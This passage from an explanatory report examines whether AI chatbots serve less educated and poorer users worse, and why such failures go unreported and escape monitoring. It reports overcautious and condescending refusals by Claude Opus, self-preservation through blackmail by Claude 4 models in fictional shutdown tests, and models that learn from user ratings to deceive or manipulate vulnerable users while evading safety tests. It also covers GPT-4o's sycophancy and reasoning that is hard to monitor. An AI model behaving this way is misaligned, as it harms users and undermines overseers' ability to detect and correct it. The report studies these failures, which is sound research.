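| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's performance hardly changed when a user biography was added. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text itself seems to have hurt its performance. Only Claude Opus did consistently worse for less educated users, and the drop was large only for the Iranian user. The paper's conclusion that all three models systematically underperform for less educated people is too broad.

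Claude Opus also refused to answer 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography and 3.0 per cent for less educated Americans. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so the lower accuracy scores partly reflect refusals.

The paper's most striking figure is that 43.74 per cent of Claude's replies to less educated users were condescending, patronising or mocking. But the researchers looked for such language only in refusals, so this is not a share of all replies. If American and foreign users were asked equal numbers of questions, Claude refused about 7 per cent of them, and the condescending refusals made up about 3 per cent of all its replies to less educated users. (Some of the mocking replies printed in the paper do contain an answer, so the researchers may have counted any reply that didn't choose one of the listed options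 as a refusal.)

Many of these replies also look like role-play. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude answered that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". It seems to have taken the biography as a character to play rather than a description of the person asking. A real user would still find this insulting and useless, but the cause would be Claude's confusion about who was speaking.

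Other refusals are harder to excuse. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it didn't want to mislead him. It also declined to tell a less educated user when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, though it answered everyone else correctly.

### Imperfect English and newer models

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026) varied how people write instead of who they say they are. The researchers started with real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, such as to draft or edit a text. They had an AI translate each into several English versions, graded from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) on content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 models that anyone can download.

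The models mostly didn't copy spelling or grammar mistakes. But when a request was badly organised or used a limited vocabulary, the reply tended to have the same weaknesses. This could help a user who wants a simple explanation, but it is less helpful to one who wants a job application, because she may be using the chatbot to get a better letter than she could write herself.

The overall quality of the replies was also 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each one-point improvement in the request, depending on which measure of the request improved. Making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points. If the effect is steady, going from the worst to the best on the most influential measure would add 0.42 points, about as much as using a model 100 times larger. The least influential measure would add 0.12 points, about as much as using a model four times larger. So a fluent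 writer with a small free model could get as good a reply as a less fluent writer with a much larger one.

These figures probably overstate the effect of language alone. A request that scores badly on content may contain less information, and any model would struggle to write a good letter from it. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better organisation made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse replies. An AI graded the replies, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55). The study also covers only the first reply. A user can ask for improvements, but this takes time and she has to notice what is wrong.

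Writing style can affect medical advice as well. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the patient's gender or the writing style of medical cases while keeping the clinical facts the same. Language models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did. But clinicians varied too, recommending fewer resources and more self-care when they read the same case as a summary or a conversation.

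Other personal details, such as race and obstacles to care, may matter less. A test of ChatGPT Health found that they had no significant effect, but it could have missed a sizeable one.

People also treat one another unequally, so a human adviser might not have been fairer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research showing that native English speakers tend to see non-native speakers as less intelligent and less trustworthy. A model that gives Alexei slightly worse answers than it gives a neuroscientist may still serve him better than a clerk who assumes he is stupid.

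### Inability or alignment failure

When Luna makes a mistake that Sol would have avoided, the likely cause is a lack of ability. The errors Llama 3 makes after reading any biography probably have the same cause. Both problems may harm poorer people more, since they are less likely to pay for a better model, but neither is evidence that a model is pursuing the wrong aim.

The refusals by Claude Opus are better evidence of an alignment failure. The model told other users when ovulation occurs, so it had the information, and its instructions were to choose one of the answers. It withheld the information because of who seemed to be asking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged misinforming people so strongly that the model avoided answering users who seemed unlikely to understand.

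They also suggest that wrong answers may come from training models partly on people's ratings. People who know little about a subject may prefer an answer that confirms what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated, a form of sycophancy. (Training on users' ratings might also teach a model to single out users who are easily manipulated.) The experiment shows that the answers differed, but not whether training on ratings was the reason.

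The replies that copied weak writing are harder to classify. If a model can write a well-organised letter but writes a muddled one because the request was muddled, it is copying the request's style when it shouldn't, and more knowledge would not help. If the request left out facts needed for a good letter, the model may have done as well as it could. Changed medical recommendations are also hard to classify, because a difference alone doesn't show which recommendation was right.

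### From invented users to real ones

Real users reveal their background more gradually than Alexei did, through their spelling, their choice of questions and the details they mention. An AI wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these are caricatures that may have exaggerated the results. Alexei's biography was in broken English, but the science questions that followed it were in standard English.

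A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could still accumulate details about a user's background. If a man mentions in March that he left school at 14, the chatbot might still have that detail when he asks about a medicine in June. Because free plans have a smaller memory, poorer users may be less exposed to this than subscribers, though they also miss the benefits of a chatbot that remembers their allergies.

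Real users also differ in what they ask and what they leave out, like the people in the British trial who didn't mention important symptoms. Comparing the answers that richer and poorer people receive would mix the effect of these differences with any unequal treatment by the model.

To separate the two, researchers could ask a varied group of users for permission to use their conversations. They could rewrite each message in fluent English without adding any facts, give both versions to the same model, and have experts grade the replies without knowing which version each reply answered. Any difference in the grades would come from the writing. They could then add the facts users had left out and measure how much that improved the answers.

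Users could almost never detect unequal treatment, because they see only their own answers. A user who is refused an answer knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a simplified or slightly wrong answer has no warning. The company could find the problem without waiting for complaints by asking its model the same questions as if from many different users and checking which of them don't get a correct answer.

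## Who complains, who appeals and how long errors last

A developer can test its own model for unequal answers, but most organisations find out about bad service when someone complains or appeals. If poorer people do this less often, organisations should take longer to discover the errors that affect them. Counting complaints by neighbourhood is a poor test of this, because a neighbourhood with few complaints may have few problems or many unreported ones.

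The raw counts don't clearly support the idea anyway. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit agencies, matched nearly a million of them to neighbourhoods. Its report, *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract*, found that the poorest neighbourhoods filed about 30 per cent more complaints per resident than those with typical incomes for their area. But poorer areas complained more about overdue debts, identity theft and credit reports, while wealthier ones complained more about taking out loans. If poor people have much more trouble with debt, they could file more complaints per resident but fewer per problem. The pattern also depends on who receives the complaints. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) used a database covering many agencies and found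 higher complaint rates in richer and better educated areas.

### Separating fewer problems from fewer reports

New Yorkers can report a dangerous or damaged street tree to the city, and several people often report the same one. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used these duplicates to measure how readily people report. The first report establishes that the problem exists. After that,

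reporting rate = further reports ÷ total time between first report and inspection.

Suppose ten fallen branches in one district each wait five days for an inspector, and people report them ten more times during those 50 combined days of waiting. That is one report every five days, so a new fallen branch would go unreported for about five days on average. If ten branches in another district waited just as long but drew only five more reports, the average delay would be ten days. The number of branches that fall in each district doesn't affect the result.

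By this method, a hazardous tree went unreported for an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. A neighbourhood one standard deviation richer than another had a reporting rate about 5 per cent higher, but the share of residents in poverty had no clear effect. Population density mattered more than income, and some demographic patterns were different in Chicago.

A wrong answer from a chatbot is more like a broken boiler, which only the people in the building know about, than a fallen tree, which any passer-by can report. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared complaints about heating and hot water from New York buildings in similar physical condition. Neighbourhoods that complained less than expected had significantly lower incomes. However, two similar buildings can have very different boilers, so it is harder than with fallen trees to tell whether fewer complaints mean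 fewer problems or less reporting.

The best evidence on private problems comes from fraud cases. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018), by an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, uses nine cases in which the authorities had both the company's customer list and the complaints against it. It divides the number of complaints in each area by the number of victims there, so the complaint rate doesn't depend on how many people the company cheated in that area.

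Areas where the median income was twice as high had 31 per cent more complaints per victim, after allowing for race, education and other factors. The racial gaps were larger. The complaint rate was 61 per cent lower in areas where all residents were black than in areas where none were, and 43 per cent lower in the same comparison for Hispanic residents. These gaps were also large when victims lost thousands of dollars and must have known about it, so Raval thinks lower trust in society is a likelier explanation than lack of information.

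Most victims in every group stayed silent. Even in the case with the highest rate, there were only 144 complaints per 1,000 victims, and in the largest case there was about one for every 2,900. The size of the loss mattered much more than income. One company took about $60 from each victim and drew 3.5 complaints per 1,000, while another took about $2,200 and drew 28. (The counts leave out people who complained only to the company or their bank. In surveys analysed by Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, victims had complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45 per cent of instances.)

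### Getting something back

Richer people get more out of complaining. *Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (2021) found that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from the poorest areas and those with the largest black populations were about 30 per cent less likely to result in compensation than complaints from areas with high incomes and few black residents. *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) analysed nearly two million CFPB complaints and attributed much of the difference to what people wrote. Consumers with more income and education were more likely to ask for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents.

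A chatbot could help with this by telling people to name a sum and attach the bank statement. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the third quarter of 2024, AI had written or substantially changed 19.9 per cent of the text of CFPB complaints from less educated areas, compared with 17.4 per cent elsewhere. The study did not test whether these complaints succeeded more often. If AI makes complaining easy for everyone, companies may give each complaint less attention. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, twice as many as the year before (CFPB, 2026), though AI may not be the reason.

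### The denials nobody appeals

Americans who buy health insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, hardly ever appeal when an insurer refuses to pay. Insurers there denied about 85 million claims for care within their networks in 2024, and patients appealed 262,982 of them, or 0.3 per cent, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). The insurers upheld 66 per cent of the appealed denials.

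Appeals succeed more often when the insurer has refused to approve treatment in advance. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage (private plans for older and disabled people), 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Those figures don't include the share of refusals that people appealed. In 2024, people appealed 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

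Out of every 1,000 refusals in Medicare Advantage that year, patients or their doctors appealed 115 and won 93. If the other 885 were wrong equally often, about 714 more patients should have had their treatment approved. But people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and if they appealed every wrong refusal, none of the 885 would be wrong. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have supplied a document that was missing the first time. The success rate is a good reason to suspect uncorrected errors, but someone would have to review a random sample of unappealed refusals to find out how many there are.

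Poorer patients seem to appeal less, although insurers deny more of their claims. Insurers denied 2.11 per cent of preventive care claims from households with incomes under $30,000, and 1.02 per cent from those with $100,000 or more, according to *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*. In a survey of 1,340 adults, *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) found that less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal. A study of 51,299 denied claims, described in UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*, also found fewer challenges on behalf of low-income patients, but no link between education and challenges.

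When someone challenged an insurance denial, income made little difference to the result. About 48 per cent of challenges succeeded for low-income households and 52 per cent for households with incomes above $100,000, according to OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025).

The researchers couldn't tell whether the patient or the doctor's office had challenged a denial, so part of the income gap may come from clinics that are short of billing staff. *Variation in medical claim denials* found that insurers initially denied 13.6 per cent of claims from doctors and other professionals who treat many poor patients, compared with 9.2 per cent from other professionals, and reversed fewer of those denials. For hospital outpatient care, though, the hospitals serving the most poor patients won more reversals than other hospitals.

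### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan eventually reviewed the unappealed findings of MiDAS, its automated unemployment fraud system, which started in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one of the system's methods was to spread a person's wages for a three-month quarter evenly over every week. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income for the other eight. MiDAS would calculate that she had earned $500 every week and flag her claim as suspicious.

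It then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave her ten days to reply. Certain answers produced an automatic finding of fraud, as did failing to reply, according to a 2023 appeal ruling published by FindLaw. The state could then take her tax refund and part of her wages.

Michigan's official review of unemployment fraud findings covered 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case (the larger numbers often quoted are closer to the count of cases). The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported that 4,955 cases had been settled on appeal and another 62,784 had never been appealed, so only about 7 per cent had gone to appeal. When the agency reviewed the rest, it reversed 85 per cent of the findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of those that an investigator had also handled. WKAR's *Michigan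 Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings overall, or 70 per cent, and refunded $20.8 million.

An earlier audit found that only 8 per cent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The unappealed findings were therefore wrong less often than the appealed ones, as expected if people with stronger cases appeal more, but most were still wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. They may have owed some of it back, but not the penalties.

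Silence was especially weak evidence of guilt here because the auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people, so they missed the deadline to appeal. The widely quoted error rate of 93 per cent covers only the first batch of accusations that the state reviewed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that this rate led Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman, to demand the full review.

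The fully automated findings stopped in August 2015, after 22 months, while a federal lawsuit was under way. Employees then took over, but a lawyer for the claimants told Metro Times that they were applying many of the same abusive standards. A class action filed in 2015 ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state's supreme court had excluded anyone from whom the agency first took money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*), so the people who lost money earliest got nothing from the settlement.

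In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed rules that officials had approved, so its errors were not an alignment failure. It is relevant to AI only for how slowly people detected and corrected those errors.

### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. Robodebt, the popular name for a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Anyone whose figures differed had to explain why, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the government billed them for a debt based on the average.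 Staff used to check about 20,000 mismatches a year, but at its height the scheme raised about that many a week.

The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. As in Michigan, the software applied the rule it was given. That rule relied on an average, which couldn't prove that someone had been overpaid, although some of these people may have been.

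People complained early, and by January 2017 they were collecting their stories on a campaign website, Not My Debt, and newspapers were covering them. The national ombudsman investigated that year but did not rule on whether the debts were lawful. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not establish a debt. The government did not bring an appeal, which would have risked a binding decision, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants could not rely on his reasoning.

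In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free lawyers, went to the Federal Court to challenge the government's use of averages as the only proof of a debt. The government cancelled the first client's debt before the court could decide. That November, it conceded a second case and stopped the practice, more than four years after the pilot began. A royal commission later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the law.

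For most of the time Robodebt ran, people who could have stopped it knew about the problem, so more complaints might not have helped much. A court case that the government expected to lose in public forced it to act.

### Business owners against the Post Office

In the UK Post Office scandal, errors lasted for years even though the victims were relatively well off, which is strong evidence that low income is not the main reason errors last. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu (then ICL), which sometimes showed money missing from a branch when none was. The people who ran the branches, called subpostmasters, were mostly self-employed business owners used to keeping accounts. Their contracts made them responsible for losses, and many paid the Post Office from their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that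 used Horizon evidence.

Alan Bates, who lost his branch in 2003 after disputing its figures, spent years finding others in the same position. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and Bates and others formed a campaign group. It took until December 2019 for the High Court to rule, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024, after a television drama made the case famous. Horizon, like MiDAS, was conventional software, and its bugs were not alignment failures. The Post Office's decision to trust the software over its users caused much of the harm.

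The subpostmasters had more money than most people on benefits, but they waited far longer for errors to be corrected. One likely reason is their isolation. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble, which was hard to disprove when there was only about one conviction a week across the country. Robodebt sent thousands of letters a week, so its victims soon found one another. An AI error that affects a few users in each town could stay hidden as Horizon's errors did, whatever those users earn.

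Together, the complaint data and the three scandals suggest that income makes a fairly modest difference to whether an error gets reported, and that errors are poorly detected for almost anyone who faces a large institution alone. Three scandals are too few to be conclusive, and people know about them only because someone eventually exposed them. Poorer people are still worse off overall, because they often have more problems to report and recover less when they complain.

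### Auditors, lawyers and charities

Poor people sometimes have advocates that small business owners lack. Legal aid lawyers see many clients with the same problem and can take a strong case to court. In Britain, the charity Child Poverty Action Group gathers cases from benefits advisers to spot patterns. It represented one of four single mothers who challenged how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, counted wages. If a payday moved because of a weekend, the software could count two months' wages in one month and cut the benefit. The Court of Appeal ruled against the government in 2020.

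Auditors can find errors without waiting for a client to complain. Michigan's auditor did this, and the Social Security Administration's inspector general confirmed that callers who dealt only with the agency's phone bot could not take the satisfaction survey. Regulators can also correct for missing complaints. Raval estimates that complaints from mostly black areas should get about twice the weight of those from a typical area. New York's parks department has considered inspecting more trees in places where people are slow to report problems.

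Outside scrutiny can help better-off consumers more than poorer ones. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed companies' replies to complaints and pointed out failings, companies paid more compensation, but Haendler and Heimer found that consumers with more income and education gained most.

Advocates may also find AI advice harder to challenge than MiDAS or Robodebt. Those systems applied the same rule to everyone and sent each person a demand for money, so a lawyer could compare the letters and find the rule. A chatbot may wrongly tell a man he doesn't qualify for a benefit but give his neighbour the right answer, and neither receives a decision to appeal. Opponents and judges catch many of the mistakes in an AI-written lawsuit, but nobody is responsible for checking the advice if it leads someone not to apply for a benefit. A charity could look for such mistakes by asking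 the chatbot about hundreds of realistic cases whose answers its advisers already know.

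## How alignment failures can stay hidden in training and monitoring

A charity that wants to check a chatbot's advice has to make up its own questions. The company that runs the chatbot has users' real questions and the chatbot's answers, and can test each model before anyone uses it. The company can therefore find unreported failures much more easily, but its usual methods work less well for a small group of users than for the majority.

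### Four ways a developer finds out

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's tests before a model's release: standard sets of questions, hands-on trials by expert staff, safety tests that focus on malicious users, and a trial release to a small number of real users. Written tests can only find failures on the kinds of message that someone thought to include, and an expert tester is unlikely to write like a man who left school at 14 and is frightened of losing his flat.

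User ratings, usually a thumbs up or down, cover messages that no tester thought of. But developers tend to look at averages, which a small group hardly affects. If an update made 2 per cent of users 10 points less satisfied and changed nothing for the rest, average satisfaction would fall by only 0.2 points. Users may also rate highly an answer that falsely reassures them.

Developers can also read samples of conversations or have software scan them. But a random sample contains few conversations from a small group of users, and reviewers can't see facts that the user left out.

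The last source is outside reports from users, journalists and researchers. Someone has to notice the failure and make the effort to report it, and in fraud cases, victims in poorer areas complained less often.

### A million conversations

A hypothetical example shows how far user reports can mislead. A chatbot has 900,000 conversations with one group of users and 100,000 with a smaller group. It fails the smaller group three times as often, but that group reports only one in a hundred failures, while the larger group reports one in ten.

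| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 9,000 (1%) | 3,000 (3%) |
| Reports | 900 (10% of failures) | 30 (1% of failures) |
| Unnoticed failures | 8,100 | 2,970 |
| Reports per 100,000 conversations | 100 | 30 |

The smaller group suffers 25 per cent of the failures but supplies only about 3 per cent of the reports (30 of 930). A developer who allowed for the size of the groups would be misled even more, because the smaller group sends fewer reports per conversation and so seems to get better service. In general,

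ratio of report rates = ratio of failure rates × ratio of detection rates,

which here is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Suppose the developer ignores the reports and has reviewers read 5,000 conversations from each group. If the reviewers recognise every failure, they will find about 50 in the larger group and 150 in the smaller one, which shows that the failure rate is three times as high in the smaller group. Multiplying each rate by the size of the group gives the true totals of 9,000 and 3,000 failures.

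A random sample could also reveal the difference if it was large enough and the developer analysed the groups separately. But a sample of 500 conversations would include only about 50 from the smaller group, with a 22 per cent chance (0.97⁵⁰) that none contained a failure. Splitting the 500 equally between the two groups would give 250 from the smaller group, with seven or eight failures on average.

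Chatbot companies don't usually know what their users earn, so it is hard for them to tell who belongs to which group. They could sample by language, by free or paid plan, or by how fluently people write, but these are rough substitutes for income, and inferring more would intrude on people's privacy.

### Training that singled out susceptible users

The example assumes that the chatbot fails one group more often but doesn't explain why. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training on user ratings could produce such a difference by itself. Their experiments are dated because they used small, very old models.

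The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users. In each round, the chatbot answered, the simulated users gave a thumbs up or down, and training made the kinds of answers that got a thumbs up more likely. The next round used the updated chatbot.

At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Some, for example, liked answers that encouraged a harmful habit. Others wanted to book a trip through a tool that didn't work. They couldn't see the error and disliked being told about it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded.

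Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, so the researchers made most users in the therapy-like conversations sensible. The other users' profiles suggested that they depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

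Nobody instructed the chatbot to do this. It would get bad ratings from the 98 per cent if it encouraged everyone and from the 2 per cent if it encouraged nobody, so the training rewarded it for using any clue that helped it tell the two groups apart. The result held even when the profiles no longer described the susceptible users as gullible.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety training, up to 75 per cent of the data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

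Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version of this filter worked in every setting. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the problem, even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2 per cent of users had done so, the scores were no different from the original model's. The chatbot's written reasoning was also little help, because it nearly always presented the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

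The experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible, but not how common it is. The users were artificial, and many of their profiles stated their weaknesses outright. Being easily persuaded is different from being poor, and a well-paid manager may reward false reassurance as readily as anyone. If poorer people seldom rate answers, training on ratings would do less to teach a model either to exploit them or to serve them well.

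### Customers who mention money worries

More recent research comes closer to the situation of users with fewer resources. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as assistants on company websites, where the company can give the assistant a goal that customers don't see. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, such as whether to accept a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher from an airline. They asked each model 20 times which option it recommended, then told it to promote the other one.

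The customer's message came in matched versions that differed by one sentence. In one version money was "extremely tight", and in the other it was "not an issue". Other pairs concerned distress, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask. The researchers counted how often the model used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to accept the company's option. They then calculated

targeting = (increase due to the goal, vulnerable version) − (increase due to the goal, matched version).

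Subtracting the second increase removes the effect of sales pressure that the model applies to everyone.

Across the nine models that anyone can download, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of all 15 models used a customer's money worries or distress to support the company's goal. When told to promote the voucher, one model gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it, although the refund was worth nearly three times as much.

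Some disadvantages did not lead to more pressure. Having nobody to ask made no difference, and the downloadable models were slightly less likely to exploit a customer's lack of knowledge than a customer's claim to be well informed.

Some newer models also did much better. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies under every version of the instruction. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in nearly a third of replies under the plain instruction, but was less likely to exploit a customer's situation when money was tight. It told one such customer not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Such targeting is therefore avoidable, although the newest Gemini model in the test did more of it than most.

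Promoting the voucher is not an alignment failure, because the company asked for it. But the plain instruction did not mention using the customer's troubles, so the models added that themselves. The customer is worse off either way, but this counts as an alignment failure only if the company would not have approved.

Jiang and colleagues also trained software to detect replies that exploited a customer's situation. Given both the customer's message and the reply, the best version was right 83 per cent of the time. But when the replies came from the downloadable models, it missed 15 to 29 per cent of the exploitative ones sent to vulnerable customers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent of those sent to the matched customers. This may be because sympathetic and manipulative sentences can use nearly the same words.

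Such a gap would distort the results from the equal sample in the invented example, but not enough to hide the problem. If reviewers missed 20 per cent of failures in the smaller group and 10 per cent in the larger one, they would find 120 and 45 failures instead of 150 and 50.

All these conversations were artificial and lasted one message, and the study didn't test whether customers would have taken the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real users. It used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, through a system designed to protect users' privacy. The AI looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

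Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude did this mostly by agreeing too readily with what the user believed. In some conversations it "confirmed" that relatives or government agencies were persecuting the user.

The risk of all these problems rose with the user's vulnerability, which in this study meant circumstances such as a mental health crisis, isolation or a major upheaval. The same AI rated both vulnerability and risk from the same conversation, so the way it rated them may explain part of the link. A person who already has a delusion also gives a chatbot more chances to agree with one.

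In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs up more often than average. This supports the main assumption behind the 2024 experiments, that some real users reward answers that may harm them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already run into this problem with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. An update that it began releasing on 24 April 2025 made the model very sycophantic. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat (2025), it also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

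OpenAI combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to reward the model in training. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because trial users had reacted well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

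Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". His account makes the model an unusually clear example of an alignment failure in a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

Users noticed within days and complained widely. OpenAI, which was also monitoring the release, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted less than a week.

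Users caught this failure quickly because the model praised almost any idea, so anyone could test it and post the result, including people with large audiences. If the update had flattered only the 2 per cent of users most likely to enjoy it, the trial users would still have been satisfied and there might have been no outcry.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. It also planned to let interested users try some models early. Early testing should catch more of the obvious faults, but people who volunteer for it probably have more time and confidence than people who rarely complain.

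### Whether better training carries over

Developers can't test every situation, so they depend heavily on good behaviour in training carrying over to other situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where it didn't. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had them act as agents with access to tools such as email. The researchers concluded that this difference largely explained the blackmail.

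Training the model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in dilemmas like those in the tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the conduct, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. However, training on such dilemmas did not improve results on separate audits, so the better test scores made remaining problems harder to detect.

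A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Although these conversations were very different from the tests, they improved the scores as much as the largest set of test-like dilemmas did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better on the separate audit. A final step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, reduced the misbehaviour rate from 19 per cent to about 1 per cent.

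These results matter for users who don't complain. Suppose the developer in the invented example trained its model on all 930 reported failures and then tested it on similar cases. Because 900 of the reports came from the larger group, the model's score could improve greatly while the smaller group's problems remained. Training the model on explanations of why the failures were wrong would be more likely to help both groups. But this is an extrapolation, because the researchers tested AI agents facing temptation, not how AI treats users with little education or money.

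*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more optimistic evidence. AI agents developed training methods for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A developer may therefore be able to fix a failure cheaply once someone has described it well enough to measure it, but there is no test for a failure that nobody has noticed.

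The same training can also affect different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Developers can use this earlier stage to improve the results of alignment training, but they can't predict a model's behaviour from the final stage alone.

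In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was still researching how training generalises. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also warns that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model might infer from someone's spelling that they had little schooling and simplify its answer without writing this down. The team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

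### One model for everyone

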